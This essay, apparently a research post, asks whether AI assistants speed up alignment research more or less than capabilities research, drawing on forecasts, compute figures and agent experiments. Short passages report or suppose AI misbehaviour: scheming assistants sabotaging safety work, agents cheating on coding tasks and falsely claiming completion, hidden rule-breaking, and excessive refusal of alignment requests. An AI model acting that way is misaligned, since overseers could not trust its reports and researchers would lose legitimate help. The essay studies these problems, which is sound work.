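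Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at the institute, made a similar argument about economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI"). He expected safe AI to depend more on mathematics and insight. He expected that developers could piece together unsafe AI from many parts and that it would benefit more from raw computing power. He therefore preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035, even if the slower world was poorer.

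*Economic growth and parallelization of work* offers one reply, that economic progress should make work less parallel, which helps the projects that are hardest to divide. AI assistance could have the same effect. If one researcher with an AI assistant can do what used to take a team of five, she does more of the project herself and doesn't have to wait for colleagues to finish their parts.

An assistant might shorten serial work, which hiring more people can't do, if it lets a researcher test an idea in a day instead of a month. Suppose assistants make AI progress 1.5 times as fast and shorten Soares's 25-year pieces of alignment work by the same factor. AGI then arrives after 17.3 years, and the alignment work is finished just in time, after 16.7. If the pieces still take 25 years, the work is finished almost eight years too late.

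How much an AI assistant speeds up safety research depends on why the research is slow. It can help a lot if the researcher spends most of her time on calculations, code or reading, but it helps less if she lacks the right concept and doesn't know what to ask for. People also disagree about whether alignment research is unusually serial. A reply to the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* cites an interview in which Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, appears to reject the idea. Both sides rely on intuition and historical comparisons, because nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence.

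### Losing the race at equal speed

One objection to human intelligence amplification that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen collects in *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that alignment research will finish after capabilities research anyway. A project that wants to build a powerful and safe AI probably has to make the same dangerous capability advances as everyone else and also do the alignment work. Speeding up all research equally doesn't change that order.

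Suppose an unsafe system takes ten years to build and a safe one takes twelve, and all the progress comes from researchers. If everyone works twice as fast, the unsafe system takes five years and the safe one six. The gap shrinks from two years to one, but the unsafe system still comes first, and there are five fewer years before it arrives in which governments might have stopped the race or somebody might have found an easier way to make AI safe.

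The smaller gap is an improvement for some kinds of danger but not others. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a single transition. If criminals use a new model to break into computers until defenders catch up, halving the gap roughly halves the damage. If the first unsafe system takes control within weeks, a one-year gap is as bad as a two-year gap.

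The same question applies to the first programme in the table. Equal speed-ups reduce its gap from a year to four months, which lowers a state risk. But if a step risk needs only four months, people lose more than three years of preparation and get no benefit from the shorter gap.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest when the safe project can never get ahead. It's weaker if part of the capability comes from compute, because safety work may then gain more from assistance than the unsafe system does. If growing compute supplies half the progress and assistance doubles the research speed of both projects, the unsafe system arrives after 6.67 years. If the safe project's last two years consist entirely of research, they shrink to one, so the safe system still arrives later, after 7.67 years. To finish first, its developers would have to do most of the alignment work before the dangerous capability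 exists, or persuade everyone else to wait.

### Less time with each generation of models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a related conclusion by looking at the models that safety researchers study. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from the most advanced models before more capable ones replace them. Other things being equal, they will have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches each new level of capability.

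Faster capabilities research can cut the time for safety research by a larger factor than it speeds up AI progress. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months. A university safety team waits two months for access and spends a month building tools, which leaves three months to study the model before the next release. If AI progress becomes 1.5 times as fast and each model improves on the last by the same amount, a new model comes out every four months. Access and tools still take three months, so the team has only one month to study each model, a third of what it had.

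An assistant that doubles the team's speed solves the problem in this case. The tools take two weeks instead of a month, and the team gets as much done in the remaining six weeks of study as it used to in three months. But if the wait for access were three months, the team would get only half as much useful study done as it used to, even with the assistant. A laboratory could help this team more by giving it earlier access than by giving it a better assistant.

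The argument is weaker for safety research that doesn't need the latest model. A team can keep studying an old model after its successor appears, especially if the team has downloaded a copy, and many findings will apply to both. The lost time matters most when the new model behaves in ways the old one didn't, or when developers need the results before they train the next model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a lot of safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They borrow a picture from Joe Carlsmith in which safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while capabilities research raises the level it has reached. The developer has to hold back when its capabilities are about to exceed what it can handle safely. An evaluation may show that a model is too dangerous to use, but this achieves little if competition prevents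 the developer from acting on the result.

A positive safety gap doesn't always mean a disaster, because if every developer waited for the safety methods, the gap would only delay the technology. Gan's pacing model is about how far a laboratory should slow down. Their paper is about nations racing to AGI, but AI assistance can shorten the time available even if nobody intends to race.

### Laws, institutions and security

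Some of the fixed time is needed for politics rather than research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss several dangers that need political solutions. For example, a country losing the race might start a war before its rival finishes an AGI, and an agreement would remove its reason to do so. They accept that language models can improve political discussion, but democratic lawmaking needs time for people to raise objections and find compromises, and institutions need time to adjust afterwards. A race also encourages companies to keep secrets, so the public has less information to base its decisions on.

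Security is a more technical example. The same paper describes a five-level scale. A company at the top level can protect itself against a well-resourced government's highest-priority operations. People generally put AI companies at level two or three, and according to the paper, quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to level four or five. A company that finishes a dangerous model before improving its security may be unable to prevent the model's theft, even if its alignment research has gone well.

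Besides the time needed to persuade people and pass laws, Benson-Tilsen worries about a threshold he calls regulatory escape. Regulators may keep control while researchers are only a little faster than they are, then lose it suddenly when the gap grows, much as they struggle to control tax evasion or pirated media.

AI assistants may help here more than the enhancement he was writing about. Most adults alive today would get little benefit from methods that make future children more intelligent, while a legislator's staff can already use an assistant to read submissions and draft a bill. But this work may be a small part of the delay. If a law takes two years to pass, and drafting and research take up six months of that, doing them four times as fast saves only four and a half months.

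The faster AI progresses, the more a fixed delay matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would come after twenty years' worth of change. AI that assists human researchers speeds up progress far less. If it made AI progress 1.5 times as fast, the same law would come after three years' worth of change, which is awkward but far easier to manage.

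*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out an argument for starting AI research early. The argument is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only after a large effort to build it has begun. The earlier that effort begins, the less advanced the supporting technology is, so the effort takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. This is easy to confuse with an argument for speed. But by 2026 a large effort was well under way, so an earlier start was no longer possible, and speeding up research now shortens the preparation time that the early start was supposed to provide.

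### Whether better thinking favours safety

According to the Karlsruhe map, Bostrom's book also argues that cognitive enhancement, meaning technology that makes people think better, could reduce the danger as well as increase it. It could increase the danger because it is one route to superintelligence, but it could also help people solve the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system from doing harm. Faster progress on both could therefore be good for safety if work on the control problem speeds up enough.

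*HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancing human intelligence, gives a reason to expect better thinking to help safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. Capabilities researchers can try something, watch it fail and try again. Safety researchers may not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system, so they have to work out in advance what could go wrong. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that smarter capabilities researchers would be more likely to understand the danger and stop.

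In the two-clock model, the first point means that m is larger than a. It may also reduce L, if a better thinker takes two years to find a concept that would otherwise have taken the field a generation. Reducing L would be especially valuable in Soares's example, where the long pieces cause all the difficulty. The second point would reduce a, because some capabilities researchers would leave or slow down.

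Yudkowsky's 2013 post is a useful warning against considering only one side of how faster economic growth affects AI safety. Growth might bring human intelligence enhancement sooner and produce more geniuses, some of whom would work on safe AI and others on unsafe AI. But the general advance of science could also leave safety researchers less time, both before and after enhancement arrived. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky suggests enhancement as a main way out of the danger, but assumes that people have already managed to delay AGI for some time. During such a delay, people with enhanced intelligence would not have to keep up with faster capabilities research.

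*Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly supports modest enhancement as a way to help humanity through the transition to superintelligence. It imagines a team created specially to work on the problem. But when a company sells an assistant to anyone who pays, most of its customers in AI research will be working on capabilities.

Today's assistants are also better at code than at research judgment, so they help most with trial and error, where Benson-Tilsen thinks capabilities research has the advantage. This doesn't settle which field gains more overall, but Bostrom's argument would be more convincing if assistants were as good at finding flaws in a theory as at finding bugs in a program.

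### Whether early time is worth less

The arguments for more time depend on safety researchers being able to use it. Many people reply that work on weak models teaches little about powerful ones, so losing a few early years does almost no harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who go on to argue against racing, give two reasons for this view: researchers often can't tell whether a result from a weak model will hold for a stronger one, and stronger models can do some of the safety research themselves. Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who adds that alignment will attract talented people and money once people are faced with a dangerous system.

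This reply has some merit, and a small change to the model shows how much. Suppose the danger is ten years away at today's pace, but safety researchers learn nothing useful for the first seven years, until AI models are similar enough to the dangerous one. They then need four years to do their work. Without AI assistance, they have three years and finish a year late.

If a and m both rise to 2, useful models appear after 4.67 years and the danger after 6.67. The safety work takes the full two years between them, so it finishes just as the danger arrives. Assistance has brought the danger 3.33 years closer, but 2.33 of those years came from the period when nobody could learn anything useful. For work of this kind, the reply is right that most of the lost time had little value.

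The remaining year is lost from the window, when time is most valuable. If one of the four years of safety work can't be shortened and the other three are halved, the work takes two and a half years and finishes six months late. Soares would expect much more of the work to be impossible to shorten. He accepts that researchers might have many more person-years near the end, but doubts they will have many calendar years, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, secrets leak, and excited people talk themselves into going ahead.

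Early safety work can also be useful for later systems. Researchers first tried training from human feedback on simulated robots, which are very different from language models, yet the basic method carried over to ChatGPT. Although the method also made models more capable, the example is a reason to doubt that people have to wait for advanced systems before they can learn about aligning them.

Even if early time is worth little, that is mainly a reason to save time for later. Assistants improve along with the models, so the acceleration may be greatest near the end. If AI progress triples in speed during the three-year window, the window shrinks to one year. Safety work that takes a year and can't be shortened would then fill the whole window, leaving no time for the rest.

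## Which kind of research gains more

In the two-clock model, safety research keeps pace only if AI assistance speeds it up enough compared with capabilities research. Which field gains more depends on the kind of work each does. Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether an idea worked, which makes AI more useful to them. Safety researchers usually need fewer chips, so extra help is less likely to leave them waiting for compute.

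### Clear feedback

A capabilities researcher who changes a training method can often find out within days whether the model's scores went up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't, and argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research. Safety researchers most want to know whether a model would misbehave if it could do serious harm, but nobody can safely run that test. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well these predict the real danger.

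Combining the results also takes judgment. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests fail independently, the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be close to 10 percent. An assistant can help run the tests in an afternoon, but the researcher still has to decide which figure is closer to the truth.

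Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make some errors harder to catch. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people overlook. Some will be ones that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name an evaluation file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

But a lot of safety research does have clear feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that improves a number, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Capabilities research isn't all about improving numbers, since it also involves interpreting results and choosing experiments.

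In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to improve safety scores for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and trying again. The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

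These agents worked with little human direction, but the result suggests that AI can help a lot with safety problems that researchers can measure. Training against only one benchmark did not produce a general improvement, so the benchmarks had to be varied. The target models were also small, and the failures were already well understood. The experiment therefore does little to address the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues, which is safety questions that have no reliable test.

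### Need for compute

Improving a model's initial training often requires large experiments, while a theorist working on alignment needs almost no compute and rarely has to wait for chips. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and each method took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The total for each failure was about 75 hours of chip time, which costs a few hundred dollars to rent.

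This advantage may not last. Carlsmith notes that safety research could need far more compute if researchers had to compare different methods of initial training. Cheap AI labour also lets researchers run more experiments, which require more money for chips. A university team with eight chips can run short sooner than a laboratory with 100,000.

Some capabilities research, such as improving prompts, also needs little compute, and METR expected no serious compute shortage at Anthropic over the next year. So the need for compute probably favours safety research overall, but by an uncertain amount.

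### Need for new ideas

Today's assistants are better at engineering than at research judgment. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) sorts alignment work by how soon AI can do it. Carrying out a specified experiment comes first, followed by open-ended technical work, such as adapting a known method to a new problem. Turning a vague worry into a precise question comes later, and deciding which research directions matter comes last.

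For example, "deceptive alignment" roughly means that a model behaves well only to hide its real goals. A researcher who wants to test for it must define it precisely enough to be confident the test measures the right thing. An assistant can suggest twenty definitions, but she still has to choose one. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to make this kind of work about twice as productive, and expected no larger jump within 18 months. But he expected AI to do nearly all specified technical work within a year. Three of the five research programmes he was considering still lacked the right precise questions.

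Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI needs less human help with ideas than this. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods to reduce seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents found good answers to precise questions, but people had already done the harder work of finding those questions when they chose the failures and the benchmarks.

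Africa's forecast for mathematics also quickly became outdated. He expected AI to automate well-specified theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than practical machine learning. At the time, the best model solved 37.5 percent of the research-level problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). This is promising for alignment theory once someone has stated a problem precisely, but finding the right statement is often the hard part.

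### Traction and combining ideas

Capabilities research might also gain more because alignment research has fewer places where extra effort produces progress, according to one of the objections that Benson-Tilsen collects in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly and try many ways to improve them. The most important alignment problems, in this argument, appear only in systems far more advanced than today's, so researchers learn less from experiments and may not know what to ask.

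Ideas in capabilities research also combine more easily than ideas in alignment research. If ten training methods all work with ten model designs and ten datasets, an eleventh method gives researchers 100 new combinations to try. A new alignment idea often narrows the possible solutions, for example by showing why a whole class of methods will fail. That can save years of work, but it gives researchers less to build on. Progress in nearby fields, such as computer hardware and neuroscience, is also more likely to help someone build a powerful AI than a safe one.

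Benson-Tilsen was writing about human enhancement, but the points about traction and combining ideas still apply to AI assistance because they concern the research problems, not who works on them. His claim that capabilities research benefits from many fairly clever people, while alignment benefits mostly from extremely clever ones, also applies, and today's assistants are more like many fairly clever people.

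His concern that enhanced people might choose careers in capabilities research does not apply to AI assistants, because an assistant works on whatever its user asks. When humans lead the research, safety researchers can also supply the patience and self-criticism that he thinks alignment needs.

How much progress researchers can make on alignment depends on how closely today's failures resemble future ones. Another objection, which Soares also raises, is that alignment research has to be done more sequentially than capabilities research.

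### Data, money and easy problems

Capabilities research has more published papers and code for AI to learn from than alignment research does. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith points out that it has few examples of good work and few experts who can judge an AI's attempts. But both fields use much of the same code, so the shortage of data mostly affects work that is specific to alignment.

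Money may matter more, because AI gets better at a task when people build the right tools for it and fix whatever goes wrong, and companies have more reason to do this for work that improves their products. Safety researchers still benefit from general assistants that commercial customers have paid for. Companies also want AI that can judge business strategies or biology experiments, which are hard to evaluate for some of the same reasons as alignment research. Carlsmith finds this encouraging, but warns that solutions to these evaluation problems might arrive too late if companies automate capabilities research first.

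Safety research may have more easy problems left than capabilities research because fewer people have worked on it. Some safety tasks also benefit from large amounts of mediocre work. A team that trains a monitor to spot hidden flaws in code can use thousands of examples written by AI, even if an expert would notice most of the flaws. A thousand mediocre ideas for training a larger model are less useful, because each needs an expensive test.

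Easy problems give safety research a temporary advantage. Once researchers solve them, the remaining problems may be the fuzzy ones that assistants help with least. The easy problems may also matter less, but even modest results are useful if developers need safety methods within a few years.

### Sabotage by a misaligned assistant

A "scheming" AI covertly pursues a goal of its own. It would have reason to sabotage research that might expose or change that goal, and less reason to sabotage research that makes AI more powerful. If developers use scheming assistants, safety research could therefore gain much less than capabilities research, or even go backwards.

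Carlsmith thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming. If the first systems that can do expert-level research resemble them, those systems may not scheme either. Researchers can also use assistants that might be scheming for work whose results they can check independently. Checking is easier with an experiment than with a philosophical argument.

Assistants can also be unreliable without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task 29 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide a step that broke the rules. Capabilities researchers face the same problems, but they can usually notice a false result more easily because they can see when a score fails to improve. Safety researchers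 also face refusals. According to Africa, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research.

### Adding up the factors

Jan Wehner tried to combine these considerations by forecasting the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times as fast. He thought his conclusions would be much the same for any speed-up between 2 and 30 times. The five safety areas were interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge), AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas were initial training, later training, data, the tools around a model, and the efficiency of training and running models.

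Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI should speed up that area sooner. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area and made his own ratings. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs. His ratings made up five eighths of each final score, and the models' ratings made up the rest. The exercise took him about a week.

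The table shows the average score for each field and how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than new ideas | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
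| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Feedback and compute have by far the largest effects, but they nearly cancel out, so the smaller factors put capabilities research ahead on average. The fields' scores still overlap somewhat. Initial training scores only 5.37, behind interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations, because it needs so much compute. Tools around a model score highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

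Wehner warned that the result is sensitive to the weights, so it is worth recalculating it with different ones.

| Change to the weights | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| All seven factors count equally | 4.34 | 7.02 |
| Sabotage counts for nothing | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Feedback counts for nothing | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Feedback and sabotage both count for nothing | 6.27 | 5.83 |
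| Weight on compute rises from 2.5 to 5.44 | 5.94 | 5.94 |

Capabilities research still gains more than safety research without the sabotage factor, so Wehner's conclusion doesn't depend on scheming AI. With zero weight on feedback, capabilities research stays barely ahead. Changing a single weight can put safety ahead only if that weight is the one on compute, and it would have to more than double. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to changes in one weight, but the underlying ratings are still guesses.

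The method also lets a strength in one factor make up for a weakness in another. Alignment theory gets the maximum 10 for compute, which accounts for 72 percent of its total score. But plenty of chips doesn't help a theorist whose assistant produces arguments that nobody can check. A method that treated poor feedback as a bottleneck would give alignment theory a lower score.

Wehner left out how easily people can divide up the work, which parts still need humans, and researchers' moves between fields. These omissions matter for human-led assistance, because a safety researcher can use AI for the engineering and do the conceptual work herself. His scores also indicate only the order in which research speeds up. With a lead of 1.24 points, capabilities research could speed up a month or five years earlier.

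### Long tasks

AI can usually handle short tasks before long ones. Wehner rates safety and capabilities research almost equally on task length, but a commenter on his forecast argued that this factor will increasingly favour safety research. When AI can do tasks that take a week, researchers will need similarly long tests to find out whether a new training method has improved the AI. They will have to speed up the tests or find a quicker measure that predicts the results.

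The most natural safety test would be to give an AI enough power to take over and wait to see whether it did, which would take even longer. Nobody can run that test safely, so safety researchers already use substitutes, many of them short. They may therefore be able to use AI on tasks lasting minutes or hours while capabilities researchers wait for results.

This objection applies only to some capabilities research. Engineers don't need to test for new abilities to measure whether a model has become cheaper to run. They can already judge initial training quickly by measuring how well the model predicts text. An AI may also need only a few hours for a task that takes a person a week.

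In Wehner's calculation, task length has too little weight to change the result. Even if safety scored 10 on it and capabilities scored 1, capabilities would stay ahead by about 0.2 points. But the commenter decided on reflection that the problem was feedback, which has a larger weight. For the two fields to tie, the feedback score for capabilities would have to fall from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below the score for safety, which means long tasks would have to make progress in capabilities about as hard to measure as progress in safety is now.

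### Shared obstacles

Some critics doubt that AI will automate either alignment or capabilities research much before the other, because the same weaknesses hold it back in both. AI is unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and it is poor at the messy reasoning needed to choose a research direction. An AI with better judgment would help alignment researchers define deception and capabilities researchers decide which expensive experiments to run.

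Improving AI's philosophical or conceptual reasoning so that it can help with safety may also speed up capabilities research. Training models on logic puzzles, for example, has improved their results on unrelated mathematics tests. Some skills might help safety much more than capabilities, but it is unclear whether developers can improve those skills alone.

Capabilities research faces the same obstacles as alignment research only to the extent that it needs the skills AI lacks. Much of it can progress through experiments with measurable results while AI's judgment is still poor. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, while alignment researchers may have to rely on human judgment.

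Suppose 80 percent of capabilities work and 50 percent of safety work is easy to check, and that assistants make this work five times as fast but don't help with the rest. Ignoring compute, capabilities researchers' output rises 2.78-fold and safety researchers' 1.67-fold. Over two years, capabilities researchers would do about 5.6 years' worth of work at the old pace and safety researchers about 3.3. If assistants later become just as good at the remaining work, both fields go five times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how the difficulty of checking work can hold back both fields and still give capabilities research a larger gain until assistants overcome it.

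## What has been measured of the gain to safety research

The best way to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research would be to measure both in the same laboratory, with the same method and over the same months. Both groups of researchers would then have the same models, so any difference in speed-up would probably come from the work itself. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison. The available evidence is mainly one week's figures on compute and two experiments in which AI agents worked on safety problems.

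### The missing comparison

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) found little data on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams. It proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects, and recommends three of them to companies that want to compare safety with capabilities research.

The cheapest way to compare how much AI helps safety research and capabilities research is to test it on tasks from both fields and see where its scores rise faster. AI laboratories already run such tests, but most cover software engineering, so somebody would have to write more tasks in areas such as interpretability. The tests also usually measure what AI can do alone, not how much it helps a researcher.

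A randomised experiment would measure more directly how much AI assistants help with safety and capabilities research. People alone, AI systems alone, and people using AI would all attempt the same safety and capabilities tasks. This is expensive because the participants have to be skilled researchers, and the results would depend on their skill and the choice of tasks.

The remaining option is to ask staff how much more productive AI makes them and compare the answers by team. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR pointed to its earlier research showing that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. A comparison between teams is useful only if they all overestimate by about the same factor. Suppose safety researchers report a fourfold gain and training researchers an eightfold one. If both groups overestimate twofold, the true gains are twofold and fourfold,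 and training researchers still gain twice as much. But safety researchers often find out later, or never, whether their work was any good, so they may overestimate more. If they overestimate threefold and training researchers twofold, training researchers actually gain three times as much.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic doesn't establish how the gain to safety research compares with the gain to capabilities research. The Indian Express reports the twelvefold gain that staff claimed as a single average for people using the best internal model, so the gain could differ greatly between teams. METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before, comes from capability scores and doesn't measure progress in safety research. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could publish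 the average for each team in future polls, which would take very little effort and probably wouldn't help a competitor much.

### One week of compute

Anthropic has published figures that compare safety with the rest of its research, but they measure compute rather than speed. They appeared in its September post on the pace of AI development, which also introduced the R&D Automation Index. Engadget reports that Anthropic wants companies to track compute so that outsiders can judge whether the pace of development is suitable.

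From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development and about 12 percent of its compute for "AI-driven" research and development went to safety, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

Safety's share was therefore twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall. The table illustrates this, assuming that Anthropic used 100 units of research compute that week and that a fifth of it was AI-driven.

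| | All research compute | AI-driven part | Percentage that is AI-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Everything else | 94 | 17.6 | 19% |

In this example, the AI-driven percentage is about 2.1 times as high for safety as for everything else. That ratio stays the same however large the AI-driven part is, as long as it is part of the total.

This would be expected if safety researchers relied more on AI than their colleagues did, but it could also happen if both groups relied on AI equally. Suppose a safety team and a capabilities team each use two units of compute on AI-driven work. The safety team uses another three units on experiments that people run, and the capabilities team uses another eight because its experiments are larger. AI-driven work then takes up 40 percent of the safety team's compute and 20 percent of the capabilities team's, even though AI does the same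 amount of work for each.

Even if safety researchers rely more on AI, they aren't necessarily making faster progress. Agents that spent a week running useless tests for deception would raise safety's share of AI-driven compute. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the distribution of compute as a sign of how far automation has gone, and don't list it among their measures of AI progress. To measure a speed-up, Anthropic would have to compare what its safety teams achieve with AI to what they would achieve without it.

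It is also unclear how much of the compute went to research that could produce new safety methods. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6 to 12 percent as going to "safety monitoring", while Globes calls it safety. More than 30,000 agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. If much of the safety compute goes to monitoring them, some of it supports the day-to-day running of capabilities research.

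Anthropic describes the figures as a snapshot. One large training experiment that week could have pushed safety's share of compute well below its usual level. The share may also have changed since Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security in November. Anthropic says measures of how it develops its models should complement tests of what the models can do, and it doesn't present the compute figures as enough to judge the pace of development.

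The 6 percent is still evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its compute assumes that safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, gave safety about a third less than that in the week it measured.

### Agents on a supervision problem

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem using weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a strong model trains on those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to perform as well as it can despite the mistakes.

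The usual score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score).

If the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right and the strong model could get 80 percent with correct labels, a student that gets 70 percent has recovered half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and reached a score of 0.23 with two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and that they shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts. After five more days and a combined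 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97.

The agents' work cost about $18,000, including model training, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost about $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid the researchers in their August study. The agents got a much better result for roughly the same money, but they worked seven times as many hours.

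These figures don't give a task speed-up, because the two researchers stopped at 0.23 and it isn't known how long they would have needed to reach 0.97. They might have done considerably better with another week, or they might have run out of ideas.

The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents may have found methods that suited two small models and a particular set of chat data, rather than a general way to learn from a weak teacher. A laboratory that counted the 0.97 as progress in safety would have greatly overestimated its gain.

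### Agents on ten alignment failures

In the August study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten alignment failures in small models, and their methods carried over better. Chen and colleagues also ran bigger searches directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each search, twelve agents worked for a week and reduced all ten failures together.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production, in which agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model's alignment scores came close to those of the released version. The training used about 2,400 examples, a hundredth to a thousandth of the number that developers of open-weight models have reported using for alignment. They warn that they trained against and measured only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the model was as well aligned overall as the released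 version.

The comparison with people is weaker than it first appears. The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas. But on three of the seven failures they covered, no human idea scored above zero without making the model less capable, so the agents needed only a small improvement to win.

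The scoring partly explains why the human ideas did so badly. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. Suppose a method closes 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third. Its ordinary average is 53 percent, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent could see this and fix it on its next attempt, but the researchers couldn't.

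On the four failures where people had a usable idea, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best of those ideas. If five agents ran the whole time, at about $4 an hour each for use of the model, they cost $172, plus a modest amount for chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents were therefore about seven times cheaper, but took about as long as a person could spend on an idea. This makes the study better evidence that AI lowers the cost of this kind of safety work than that it finishes any one piece sooner. Cheap searches can still speed up a safety team's output, because one researcher can start ten in the same afternoon.

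Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This is close to human-led assistance, but the experiment tested only the agents' part. Nobody measured how much more a safety team would get done this way.

Neither experiment included capabilities tasks, so they can't show whether safety or capabilities research gains more. Karpathy's agent searched for improvements to training code in much the same way and made training 11 percent faster, but it is hard to compare that with halving a model's rate of deception. One way would be to estimate how long skilled people would take to get each result without AI. Both safety studies come at least partly from Anthropic, which sells the models the agents used, so independent replications would be valuable.

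### Problems that come with a score

The experiments probably overstate the gain to safety research as a whole, because they used problems that suited AI. Chen and colleagues say they chose failures that already had public benchmarks, where progress was limited by researchers' time, and where automation was relatively safe because fixed tests would judge the results. These are sensible criteria for a first experiment, but the first two also make a large gain more likely. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

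The weak-to-strong study is about a problem of that harder kind, but its experiment avoids the main difficulty. Anthropic could score its agents because it had the correct answers to the test questions. If an AI system were doing work that people couldn't judge, nobody would have those answers. Researchers couldn't calculate the gap or how much of it a method had recovered, so the agents would have no score to improve.

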